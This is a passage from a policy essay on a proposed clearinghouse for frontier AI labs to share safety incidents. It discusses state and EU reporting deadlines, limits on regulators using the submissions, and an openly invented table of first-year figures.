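It is harder to decide whether a submission should start a deadline for reporting to the government. Labs would share less if it did, as the Frontier Model Forum warns. But if it didn't, a lab in California could tell five competitors about a disaster on the first day and the state on the fifteenth, which would be difficult to defend in public.

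The deadlines already depend on what the lab knows. Suppose lab A reads the alert about B's flaw on January 13, 2027 and searches its old conversations. At 10:00 on January 15 it finds that a user pieced together instructions for a toxin that put 60 people in hospital. If all three laws apply, A has until 10:00 on January 18 to tell New York, and until January 30 to tell California and the EU. If someone has died, the EU deadline under the code is January 25. If more people are in imminent danger, A has to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, by 10:00 on January 16.

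The alert didn't trigger any of these deadlines, because it told A about a flaw, not an injury. A would have had no deadline if it had never searched its records, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to advise against searching. The clearinghouse should therefore require members to check their records after every serious alert.

The Frontier Model Forum also warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if authorities expect a full analysis of the causes. This concern is reasonable in general but applies less to these two states, which ask only for a "short and plain statement" and let developers amend it later. A 72-hour deadline therefore seems manageable.

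People will probably disagree most about enforcement. Neither state's law appears to stop officials from using a report against the company that filed it. A promise not to do so, like the FAA's, would probably make labs more open with the clearinghouse, but a lab could also submit evidence of its own negligence just to prevent officials from using it.

A narrow bar would avoid most of this. Regulators would promise not to use the submission, or anything the clearinghouse wrote about it, to punish the contributor. The bar wouldn't cover crimes or false submissions. Regulators could still use the lab's own logs, emails and test results, and would have to prove from those records when the lab learned of an incident. The lab could choose to show its dated receipt if that helped its case. Regulators couldn't use B's warning to the others against it, but they could still punish B for having ignored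 the flaw.

Rivals could also report one another. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the page for the state's reporting portal, invites members of the public as well as developers to report critical safety incidents. An engineer at lab C who recognised B as the lab behind an alert could therefore report it. The Frontier Model Forum's list of permitted uses doesn't mention reporting another company to an authority. The clearinghouse should explicitly allow such reports for incidents the law covers, and tell contributors so before they submit anything, since a ban would let labs use its confidentiality rules to hide those incidents.

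### The invented clearinghouse's first year

This table uses made-up figures to show what the clearinghouse might publish on April 1, 2028 about its work in 2027. The clearinghouse's staff and auditor see the middle column, and the public sees only the last one.

| Measure | Internal figure | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Users at the end of the year | 20 | All 20 names, with size bands |
| Income | $6.0 million, 78% of it from the six large labs | The same, with the fee formula |
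| Submissions | 63 | 60. Three concern flaws that some labs haven't fixed, and move to a later report. |
| – led to an alert | 22 | 22 |
| – went into the monthly bulletin | 8 | 8 |
| – repeated a known flaw | 12 | 12 |
| – fell outside the scope | 8 | 8 |
| – analysts couldn't reproduce, or the contributor withdrew | 8 and 2 | 10, as one figure |
| Alerts sent on time | 19 of 22 | 86% |
| Failed tests that labs fixed within 30 days | 46 of 61 | 75% |
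| Failed tests that labs fixed within 90 days | 57 of 61 | 93% |
| Alerts corrected or withdrawn | 3 | 3 |
| Applications refused | 1 of 3, for weak security | The same, without the name |
| Requests for original transcripts refused | 2 of 9, for weak security | The same, without the names |
| Appeals | 2, of which 1 succeeded | The same |
| Breaches of the limits on use | 2 | 1–5 |
| Court orders and government requests for files | 1 | 1, unless the order forbids it |
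| Audit recommendations | 5, of which 4 are complete | The full text, with reasons for anything removed |

The published outcomes add up to 60, so readers can see what happened to every submission in the total. The auditor should confirm that the total and its parts pass the disclosure rules. The auditor should also confirm that the three held-back reports concern unfixed flaws, because the clearinghouse could otherwise use that exception to hide its worst cases.

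Leaving out unfixed flaws also makes the fix rates look better than they are. The clearinghouse should say so beside the figures and recalculate the 2027 rates once the missing cases are safe to include. It should also explain in general terms why the three alerts were late. A shortage of analysts would call for a larger budget, but a lab that delayed an alert by arguing about its severity would be a reason to change the rules.
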